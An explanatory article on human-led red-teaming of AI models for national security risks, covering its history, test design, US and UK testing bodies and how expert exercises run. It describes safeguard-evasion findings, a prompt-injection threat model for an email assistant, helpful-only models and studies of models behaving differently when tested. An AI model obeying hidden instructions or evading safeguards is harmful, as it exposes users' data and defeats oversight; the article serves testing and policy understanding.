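# Human-led red-teaming of AI models for national security risks

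## What is human-led red-teaming?

Human-led red-teaming is a way of testing an AI model in which people, often subject experts, look for harmful behaviour by asking the model questions and using its answers to choose the next ones. The models are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to respond to written requests, or "prompts". Companies use the method to look for anything from abusive language to leaks of private data. Government experts focus more narrowly on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapon, and whether its safeguards would keep that help from people who would misuse it.

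The word is much older than language models, and its meaning has shifted on the way.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its enemy. The term became established in the United States during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

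American defence planners later used red-teaming for more than playing the enemy. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a committee advising the US Secretary of Defense, describes a red team as a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. Some red teams are surrogate adversaries. A Navy programme dating from the early 1970s, for example, looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. Others are devil's advocates. In 1998 a committee under Donald Rumsfeld reviewed the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat from ballistic missiles. According to the board, red teams can fail because they lose their independence, are too far removed from decisions to influence them, or play an adversary who thinks exactly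 as they do. The last of these is also a risk in AI testing, where a specialist may have to imagine what a far less skilled person would ask.

Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to find weak points in classified systems. The current official definition, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a red team as a group authorized to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" so that the defenders can improve. Such an exercise has a fairly clear outcome because the team either gets in or does not.

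Red-teamers test an AI model by talking to it, rather than by breaking into a network. In an early large exercise in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers with no specialist training try to get harmful answers from language models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists an Anthropic dataset from that year with about 38,000 human-generated entries. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight models. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, or to reveal a made-up credit card number.

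None of this required breaking into a computer. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published two months later by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), argues that "prompt hacking" has more in common with stress-testing software than with a simulated attack, and that it leaves out real attacks on AI systems, such as stealing the model itself. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues heard the same objection in their 26 interviews for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. One cybersecurity practitioner told them that his colleagues look at tests for fairness or ethics and say "that's not really red-teaming". Majumdar and colleagues object instead that red teams used to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly test what they have already built.

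Both complaints are fair as history, but a government that wants to know what a finished model could do in the wrong hands still has good reason to start by questioning it. This approach misses whatever lies outside the conversation. For example, CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) explains that how much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's existing skill, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. A test of the model alone can partly imitate the attacker, but it cannot reproduce the network.

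The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) puts less emphasis on the novelty of AI red-teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, defines red-teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation. It treats this as part of the wider testing and evaluation of AI, which it considers a form of ordinary software testing, a field with four decades of practice. It argues that the usual reasons for treating AI as a special case also apply to other software. Software could kill people long before language models existed, and in the 1980s faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Car braking systems already have to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Conventional programs can also be unpredictable, because some faults appear only when operations run in the wrong order.

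This is persuasive about how to organise the work, and NIST (2025) has since tried something similar in a pilot that combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing. It helps less with the hardest part of a national security test. A person has to recognise on sight any answer that would help someone build a weapon, because nobody can write down every such answer in advance. Testing a braking system is easier in this respect because engineers can write a specification and check for departures from it.

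### Three ways to question a model

Suppose a school wants to test an AI maths tutor. The tutor should be good at algebra and give pupils hints rather than solutions.

An **automated evaluation** is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software gives to a model and scores. For the tutor, that could be 500 algebra problems with known answers. When answers are open-ended, the scorer is often a second AI model, called an autograder, that follows a marking scheme. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States and the United Kingdom, recommends such tests for their scale and consistency in its joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance also warns that automating draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily mark, and tells them to check the autograder against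 human judgement on a sample of answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes these tests as a common instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every objective.

In **automated red-teaming**, software writes the hostile inputs and revises them based on the replies. For example, a second AI model can send the tutor messages written as if by a pupil trying to get the solution, perhaps thousands of them overnight.

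In **human-led red-teaming**, a person questions the model and adapts the questions to its answers. For example, an experienced maths teacher spends an afternoon testing an AI tutor and notices that its hints, though each is harmless alone, add up to the full solution. No one had listed this failure in advance. The teacher drops the planned questions and spends the next hour finding out which topics it happens in.

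Testers commonly use the methods together. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described running automated question sets first, as broad but shallow indicators, after which human experts use the results to decide what to examine more deeply. (The institute, UK AISI for short, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.) The paper separately listed uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with a model than with the tools they already had.

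### Capability tests and safeguard tests

In the same document, UK AISI described red-teaming as experts spending time with a model "to test its capabilities and break model safeguards". This covers two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, while safeguard tests check whether the protections hold against someone trying to misuse the model. People in the field often blur the two. CSET found people using "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", the practice of drawing out the best a model can do.

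The difference matters because a transcript, the stored record of an exchange, can mean different things. For example, a tester might ask the maths tutor outright for the solution to an equation.

| What the transcript contains | Read as a capability test (can it solve the equation?) | Read as a safeguard test (does it withhold the solution?) |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor declines | No information; it may know the solution perfectly well | The protection held on this attempt |
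| The tutor gives a full solution, which is wrong | Evidence of weakness at algebra | The protection failed, though the pupil gained nothing |
| The tutor gives a full, correct solution | Evidence of ability | The protection failed, and it mattered |

A capability tester who scores refusals as failures will underestimate the model's ability. The international network's guidance therefore allows evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of that ability to change their prompts between runs to reduce refusals, provided they record each change. In a safeguard test, the same changes are the attack, and the effort they take is part of the result. Readers can easily misinterpret a transcript if they don't know which test produced it or which safeguards were on. CSET suggests that safeguard tests should perhaps always include a copy of the model without safeguards for comparison.

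UK AISI's first published results include a capability finding and a safeguard finding. For the first, its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. For the second, the institute worked with the company Faculty AI to try to get past the safeguards of language models. Basic prompting worked at once, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Weak safeguards are a small problem when a model knows little, but they become a serious one as its knowledge grows.

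### Threat models

Before testing begins, the designers of a red-teaming exercise have to define a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI model, with what skill and resources, and for what purpose. In a survey of red-teaming software, CSET treats the threat model as the basis for all other design choices because it determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm.

CSET uses the example of a bank that hires a team to try to break into its vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. The equipment for one test can spoil the other, since a visitor carrying lockpicks will make the staff suspicious. A bank that tests only for burglars and finds its vault secure still doesn't know whether a smooth talker could get in, and may feel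 safer than it should.

Two of CSET's worked examples show how much the threat model changes what testers look for. The first is an AI assistant that can read and send a company's email. Attackers with some knowledge of the system could hide instructions in a message, which the assistant may obey, leaking private data. The second is a general chatbot with some knowledge of law. There is no attacker in this case, but ordinary users may believe false legal advice, act on it and be fined. A tester would therefore look for false statements about the law from the chatbot, but would not even record them when testing the email assistant.

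In national security tests, the assessment of danger depends heavily on how skilled the imagined user is. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, described the worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as AI lowering the barrier for non-experts. Under that threat model, an answer can be alarming even if any trained chemist would find it elementary. If the feared user is a trained chemist, the same answer is no help, and testers should look for help with the problems that hold up specialists. Two competent red teams that assume different users could therefore disagree about the danger of the same transcript without either making a mistake.

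It is also hard to play a malicious actor convincingly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), warns that organisations may be unable to simulate such an actor's time, resources or niche expertise. It adds that a model usually helps with only some of the tasks in a chain, and that the remaining tasks may require materials, equipment or a means of distribution that no chatbot can provide.

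### What governments test, and why they need experts

Government testing for national security covers three broad areas:

- **Cyber:** whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them, or help a person to do so.
- **Chemical and biological:** whether it can help someone design, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon.
- **Nuclear and radiological:** whether it can do the same for a nuclear weapon or a device that spreads radioactive material.

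The American draft guidance includes all of these in its misuse scenarios. UK AISI began in 2024 with two workstreams, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. Both areas also appear in AISI_PLACEHOLDER.

*Correction: I left a placeholder in the sentence above. Its ending should read "appear again in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*."*

Each area needs expert testers, because a lay tester cannot tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. In its early work, UK AISI found that language models sometimes coached users better than a web search could, but were also wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. In cyber testing, a tester can check the model's code by running it on an isolated machine, but nobody can responsibly test instructions for a weapon that way. According to the American guidance, realistically imitating a malicious actor may be too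 dangerous or unethical to attempt. In those cases, an expert has to judge the model's answers by reading the transcript.

Such experts are scarce, and some of what they know is secret. The same guidance describes information about chemical and biological weapons risks as potentially "closely guarded", says that AI developers may lack both the expertise and access to this information, and assigns government agencies to coordinate work on sensitive risks in classified settings. Some testers therefore need security clearances, because they can't judge whether a model has come close to a secret unless they are allowed to know it. Their assessments can be sensitive too, since knowing which answers are right and which are wrong would help someone trying to build the weapon. Plenty of testing needs no clearance, including much of the work on cyber and general biology, but the people able to assess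 answers about nuclear weapons mostly work for governments or their laboratories.

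## Which government bodies test AI models, and who gave them the task?

In the United States, the most detailed public assignment of this work was in NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. A president can use such a memorandum to give federal agencies tasks and deadlines, but not to oblige private companies to do anything. A later president can also replace it, as Donald Trump did in June 2026. Since then, the division of work has rested on agreements between departments, agreements with companies, and an executive order that deals only with cyber capabilities.

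### What Biden assigned in 2024

In section 3.3 of his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden divided testing by subject and by whether it was classified. He put the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, in charge of unclassified testing before release and made it the main point of contact for AI companies. The institute's subjects included cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. Within 180 days, it was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release. All of this testing was voluntary for the companies.

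Biden assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. He gave it 120 days to develop a quick, systematic way to test whether models could help with offensive cyber operations. He assigned nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons. This was the only area in which he did not let the US AI Safety Institute lead the unclassified work.

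Classified testing for chemical and biological risks was the least settled part. Biden gave the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the US AI Safety Institute 210 days to draw up a roadmap, and gave Energy 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap had to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons. International treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and a secret laboratory where specialists ask an AI model how to make them could look to another country like a weapons programme.

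Any agency that tested a model had 30 days to share its results with the US AI Safety Institute, which would pass serious findings on to the developer. A company could therefore deal mostly with one office even if several agencies tested its model. Biden kept the institute out of testing whether AI systems were good enough for the government's own national security work, and left that to whichever agency wanted to use the system.

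### The nuclear clause

In section 3.3, human-led red-teaming appears only in paragraph (f)(iii), on nuclear and radiological testing. Biden gave the Department of Energy 120 days to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic tests, in close coordination with the NSA and the US AI Safety Institute. The wording is slightly softer than in the cyber paragraph, where he told the NSA to develop a capability. NNSA's facilities had to be able to run classified and unclassified tests and to use restricted data, a legal category that includes nuclear weapon design.

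Part of the job was to create automated evaluations and update them regularly. A fixed set of questions quickly becomes outdated because once models can answer all of them, the score no longer shows whether the next model knows more.

NNSA also had to develop "an interface for enabling human-led red-teaming", which Biden did not define further. An interface is generally the software through which a person puts questions to a model and reads its answers. This one would sometimes have to run where an expert can mention classified facts without leaking them, unlike a public chat website, which would send whatever the expert typed to a company's servers.

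The question sets and interface are useful only with a model to test, so the paragraph also required "technical and legal tooling" for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely. The models could be the government's own, open-weight or proprietary. Open-weight models are easier to move because anyone can download them. A proprietary model is one of its developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer will want legal protection against theft or reuse. The government also needs a safe way to load the model onto classified computers.

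The deadlines, counted from the day Biden signed, were as follows:

| Deadline | What the Department of Energy had to do |
|---|---|
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | Seek to develop the testing capability |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | Use it for initial evaluations of a frontier model, finishing no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model |
| 270 days (21 July 2025), then at least yearly | Send the president an assessment of the past year's evaluations |

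The 30 days began only when NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level", so months of negotiation with a company would not count toward the limit. Within that time, NNSA had to test the model largely as it arrived and, where appropriate, after changes that might improve its performance, such as fine-tuning (training it further on selected material).

The yearly assessment had to summarise the findings on each model and recommend any corrective action, including steps to prevent the disclosure of restricted data. It also had to state briefly whether the tools and methods behind the findings were adequate. This last requirement may have been the most valuable, because a president who learns only that a model raised no concerns cannot tell whether the test could have found any.

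Biden ordered the means of holding a human-led exercise but did not explicitly order anyone to hold one. The next day, in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the Department of Energy described its task more broadly, as leading evaluations of nuclear and radiological risk "including red teaming".

All of these deadlines fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order, which NSM-25 built on, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. He left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months.

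### How the agencies share the work

The Energy and Commerce departments had agreed on much of this division before Biden signed NSM-25. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce, signed in July and August 2024, gives Energy the lead on all evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, classified or not. Energy also carries out evaluations for chemical and biological threats. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations for other threats, including chemical, biological and cyber threats. The departments' work therefore overlaps on chemical and biological threats, and the agreement provides for regular meetings to coordinate their work.

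Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for access to models on behalf of both departments. This spares companies from negotiating twice, but NNSA's access to proprietary models then depends partly on Commerce's relationship with those companies.

Under the agreement, each department intends to share its red-teaming techniques and outcomes, and the officials in charge on each side intend to talk regularly about red-teaming and national security. The Energy Department can brief Commerce staff on classified conclusions if those staff have the right clearance and a need to know. The agreement creates no legal obligations and transfers no money. It runs for five years, until August 2029, but either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

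In November 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a wider group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the US AI Safety Institute. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests together and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

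A taskforce like this partly solves the shortage of experts. The Commerce Department employs few people who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, while an Energy Department laboratory may have the specialists but no contract with the model's developer.

### Agreements with AI companies

None of these arrangements gives the government a right to see a model before release, so it relies on agreements with developers for early access. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier AI company.

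In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre remained the companies' main contact for testing.

CAISI also widened its access to models through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement reported that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

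Under the agreements, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which suits capability tests. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. A weapons specialist from a national laboratory could therefore question a company's model under an agreement negotiated by CAISI. It is unclear from the announcement how often this happens, because the figure of 40 covers all evaluations, automated or human-led.

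### Executive Order 14409

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about defending computer networks, but its third section sets up a new route for testing AI models.

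Trump ordered officials to develop, within 60 days, a classified benchmarking process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials. Commerce, through the director of NIST, has only a consulting role in this section of the order, and the order does not mention CAISI.

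Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

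Under the order's second item, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before the trusted partners receive it. News reports often describe this as 30 days before release, which could suggest a public launch, but the public may get the model later than the partners do. An expert exercise under the order would have to fit within that period, which may be shorter than 30 days, unless the developer agreed to further access. The 30 days in NSM-25 instead limited how long NNSA could spend on a test.

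Trump expressly stated that the section does not authorise the government to require a licence or official approval before release. A Congressional Research Service briefing identifies possible gaps in a voluntary scheme. A major developer may decline to join, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks. According to the same briefing, however, the administration has also acted without consent, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

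The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

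The order does not mention red-teaming, and a benchmark is usually an automated evaluation. Officials with access to a model could also have experts question it by hand, but Trump did not tell them to. The new route does not cover chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

### What survives of the duty to provide for human testing?

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". Its main subject is how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, and most of what it requires on testing concerns the systems they will use. Set beside the nuclear clause of 2024, its public text looks like this:

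| NSM-25 on nuclear and radiological testing | Nearest equivalent in the public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| NNSA seeks to build a capability to test models for these risks | None |
| NNSA creates and updates automated evaluations | The defence secretary, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence submit standard methods for testing AI |
| NNSA develops an interface for human-led red-teaming | None, though partnerships with companies "may include" joint red-team exercises |
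| NNSA can move models securely into its test facilities | Agencies exchange data and models for use in their own missions |
| The Energy Department completes evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model | None |
| The Energy Department reports yearly on findings and on the adequacy of its methods | None |

The memorandum also calls for a plan for computing facilities that should include an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The range could host expert red-teaming, but the memorandum does not specify what would happen there.

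Red-teaming is mentioned only in section 4(c). Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The agencies must form these partnerships but can choose whether to include joint red-team exercises, which are listed as an option alongside sharing intelligence about threats and helping to vet staff.

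The partnerships also have a different purpose: to help secure American AI technology, including against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. A red team with that purpose might try to copy a model or break into a data centre. It could also test whether the model would help someone build a weapon, but the section does not call for that.

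The public text of the memorandum keeps no duty to provide for human-led testing of nuclear risk or any other misuse risk. It also drops the interface, the nuclear testing programme and the yearly statement on methods, and it does not mention Commerce or CAISI. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, which could contain some of what the public text lacks.

Testing may continue even though the duty to do it is gone. NSPM-11 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers alone and does not forbid NNSA to keep testing. The agreement between Energy and Commerce also appears to be intact, since it is older than NSM-25, rests on the two departments' own statutes, and is not mentioned in either of the June documents. But it only states what the departments intend to do. An official who wants money for a red-teaming interface could once cite a presidential instruction,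 and now has to argue for it on other grounds, at least in public.

Two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations interpret the change differently. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Biden routed frontier model testing through a civilian standards body, whereas Trump moves it into the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policies that affect those agencies.

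Nguyen's account fits cyber testing, where Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director the decisive role, but it fits other misuse testing less well. NSM-25 had already left each agency to judge the AI it wanted to use, and most of the testing in NSPM-11 is of that kind. Checking that a system works reliably for a soldier is different from checking whether it would help a terrorist. Horowitz may well be right that there is continuity in how the agencies use AI, but the nuclear clause has no successor in the public text.

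### From CAISI to CAISSI

In October 2026, news reports began to write "CAISSI", with a second S. This is the same centre, which NIST's page now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name very probably results from an executive order Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to official federal documents and communications, according to Sophia Compton's Fox Business report, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

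The centre's mandate is close to the one from 2024. It is still the companies' main contact, makes voluntary agreements with them, and leads unclassified evaluations. Its stated focus is on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate no longer names autonomy or risks to civil rights, both of which Biden had included. The centre now also assesses foreign AI systems, measuring their capabilities and looking for hidden behaviour and foreign influence. Its guidance for evaluating uplift is still a draft, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

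The centre has these duties, but no law establishes it. Until Congress passes one, a commerce secretary can reshape the centre, as Lutnick did in 2025. On 25 June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lasted four days in April 2026 and his successor, Chris Fall, about three months, as Representative Ro Khanna complained in a letter to Lutnick (2026). The director of NIST has since been acting director. In November an Associated Press (AP) report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's budget at $10 million a year. Two former officials told the AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political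 interference with the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

### The British institute

Britain gives much of this work to a single body. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now UK AISI in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual one, which implies that the £360 million covers several years.

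UK AISI focuses on cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It also studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The newspaper does not list nuclear weapons among the main risks. The institute has its own red team and works with British national security agencies, so it can combine technical testing with advice from people who follow the threats.

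Like its American counterpart, the institute depends on developers' cooperation. It has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. Even so, it can get early access to sensitive models. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, when the company was withholding the model from the public because of its cyber capabilities. In return, the institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and they try to fix them and report back.

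## How does an expert red-teaming exercise run?

Most public information about these exercises comes from the companies that supplied the models. The fullest account, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes how UK AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as OpenAI's. Both companies had reason to present the work as a success, so their accounts are better evidence of how an exercise runs than of how well it went.

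### Getting the model

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers the version of a model it plans to release, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It gives them more access when a test requires it. UK AISI received "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. UK AISI also received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so testers could examine one component at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave government testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse.

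An unprotected copy of the model is useful even in a safeguard test. Anthropic reports that having one let testers score harmful answers more precisely, presumably because they could see the model's unrestricted answers. They could then judge whether a fragment that got past the safeguards would help an attacker.

However, generous access makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have these tools, and UK AISI found some failures that a malicious user would have had much more trouble reaching. A list of failures can make a product look weaker than it is unless the testers also list the protections that were off.

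It can also be unclear which model the testers saw, because developers often keep changing a model until its release. In 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had access to several checkpoints, or saved copies, of an OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a copy of it without safeguards. The wording is careful because outside testers usually have to take the developer's word that the model they tested matches the one the public will get.

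### Choosing the imagined attacker

The organisers next settle on a threat model. They start from what officials know about real threats and what the developer forbids, and should finish with a set of scenarios and a rule for what counts as a finding.

The choice of which threat to test can determine an exercise's conclusion. In September 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon, and Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help. The higher one concerns the development of new weapons, which is limited by the scarcity of expert talent. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace such talent. An exercise that tested only for help with new weapons would have produced a fairly reassuring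 report, even though the model had crossed the lower threshold.

Testers often take their definition of misuse from the developer. UK AISI tested for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies define it, and Anthropic gave testers specific prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers. Anthropic argues that this kept testers from "searching blindly for weaknesses". It probably saved time, but testers who work from a company's list are less likely to find a danger the company overlooked.

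*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes a more extreme case. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red-teaming, most of them working on commercial products or in universities. A crisis management expert invited to test a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A system could pass that test and still be dangerous in ways the list didn't cover. When asked whom they were trying to protect, testers gave vague and inconsistent answers.

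For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model. OpenAI calls this "expert probing" and reserves "red-teaming" for attempts to break safeguards, but both are human-led red-teaming in the wider sense. Experts who choose their own scenarios can go beyond the company's list, but their results are harder to compare because each expert may have tested something different.

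### Finding the testers

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups of people who do this work: hired experts, contractors from outsourcing firms, crowdworkers paid by the task, and unpaid volunteers. National security exercises rely mainly on hired experts. UK AISI's team for the OpenAI tests combined red-teaming specialists with biosecurity specialists. The combination is useful because a biologist who would recognise a dangerous answer may give up at the model's first refusal.

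Exercises go wrong at this stage when the testers' expertise does not match the goal, a risk CSET (2025) raises, or when the organisers treat testing as junior work. In one government project Ren and colleagues describe, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Outside experts also have to accept conditions. OpenAI's third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay them, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

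Public exercises recruit much more widely. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three that they helped to organise in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The exercises run with NIST and with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) looked for different kinds of harm from national security tests, but they are among the better-documented examples of how to organise many testers.

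The NIST exercise was part of a pilot called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get its facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew testers from the 30 highest scorers for a follow-up at a cybersecurity conference, where two teams tested products from four developers. These testers also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.

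In Singapore's exercise, testers from nine countries looked for cultural bias in nine languages, some in person and some online. The expertise they needed was local knowledge, since an outsider could easily miss an insult that any resident would notice. The exercise also produced data for new automated tests.

ARIA's qualifying round selected people by ability rather than credentials. A security agency could use a similar round to find people who are good at getting past safeguards. The round would have to use harmless subjects, because the agency could not reasonably invite 457 strangers to look for advice on weapons.

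### Briefing them

Testers start with instructions on what to look for, how long they have and what they must not do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined how much these instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways the instructions differ.

| What differs | Range across the exercises and methods |
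|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks |
| Definition of harm | None, a short gloss, or detailed categories with criteria |
| Testers' expertise | No requirement, up to licensed professionals |
| System under test | A simple chatbot, or an AI agent that can act on other software |
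| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions for people; for AI testers, often an order to ignore ethical limits |
| Testers' role | Questioning only, or also judging and reporting |
| Scoring | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a running score that guides the next attempt |
| Format of findings | Free-form notes, or a fixed template |
| Time and other limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks; sometimes a cap on the number of questions |
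| Timing | Everyone together in a room, or each tester alone at any hour |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prizes, or an appeal to help make AI safer |

Two teams can test the same system for the same type of harm with almost entirely different instructions, and readers of their reports may never learn this. Some organisers publish their instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

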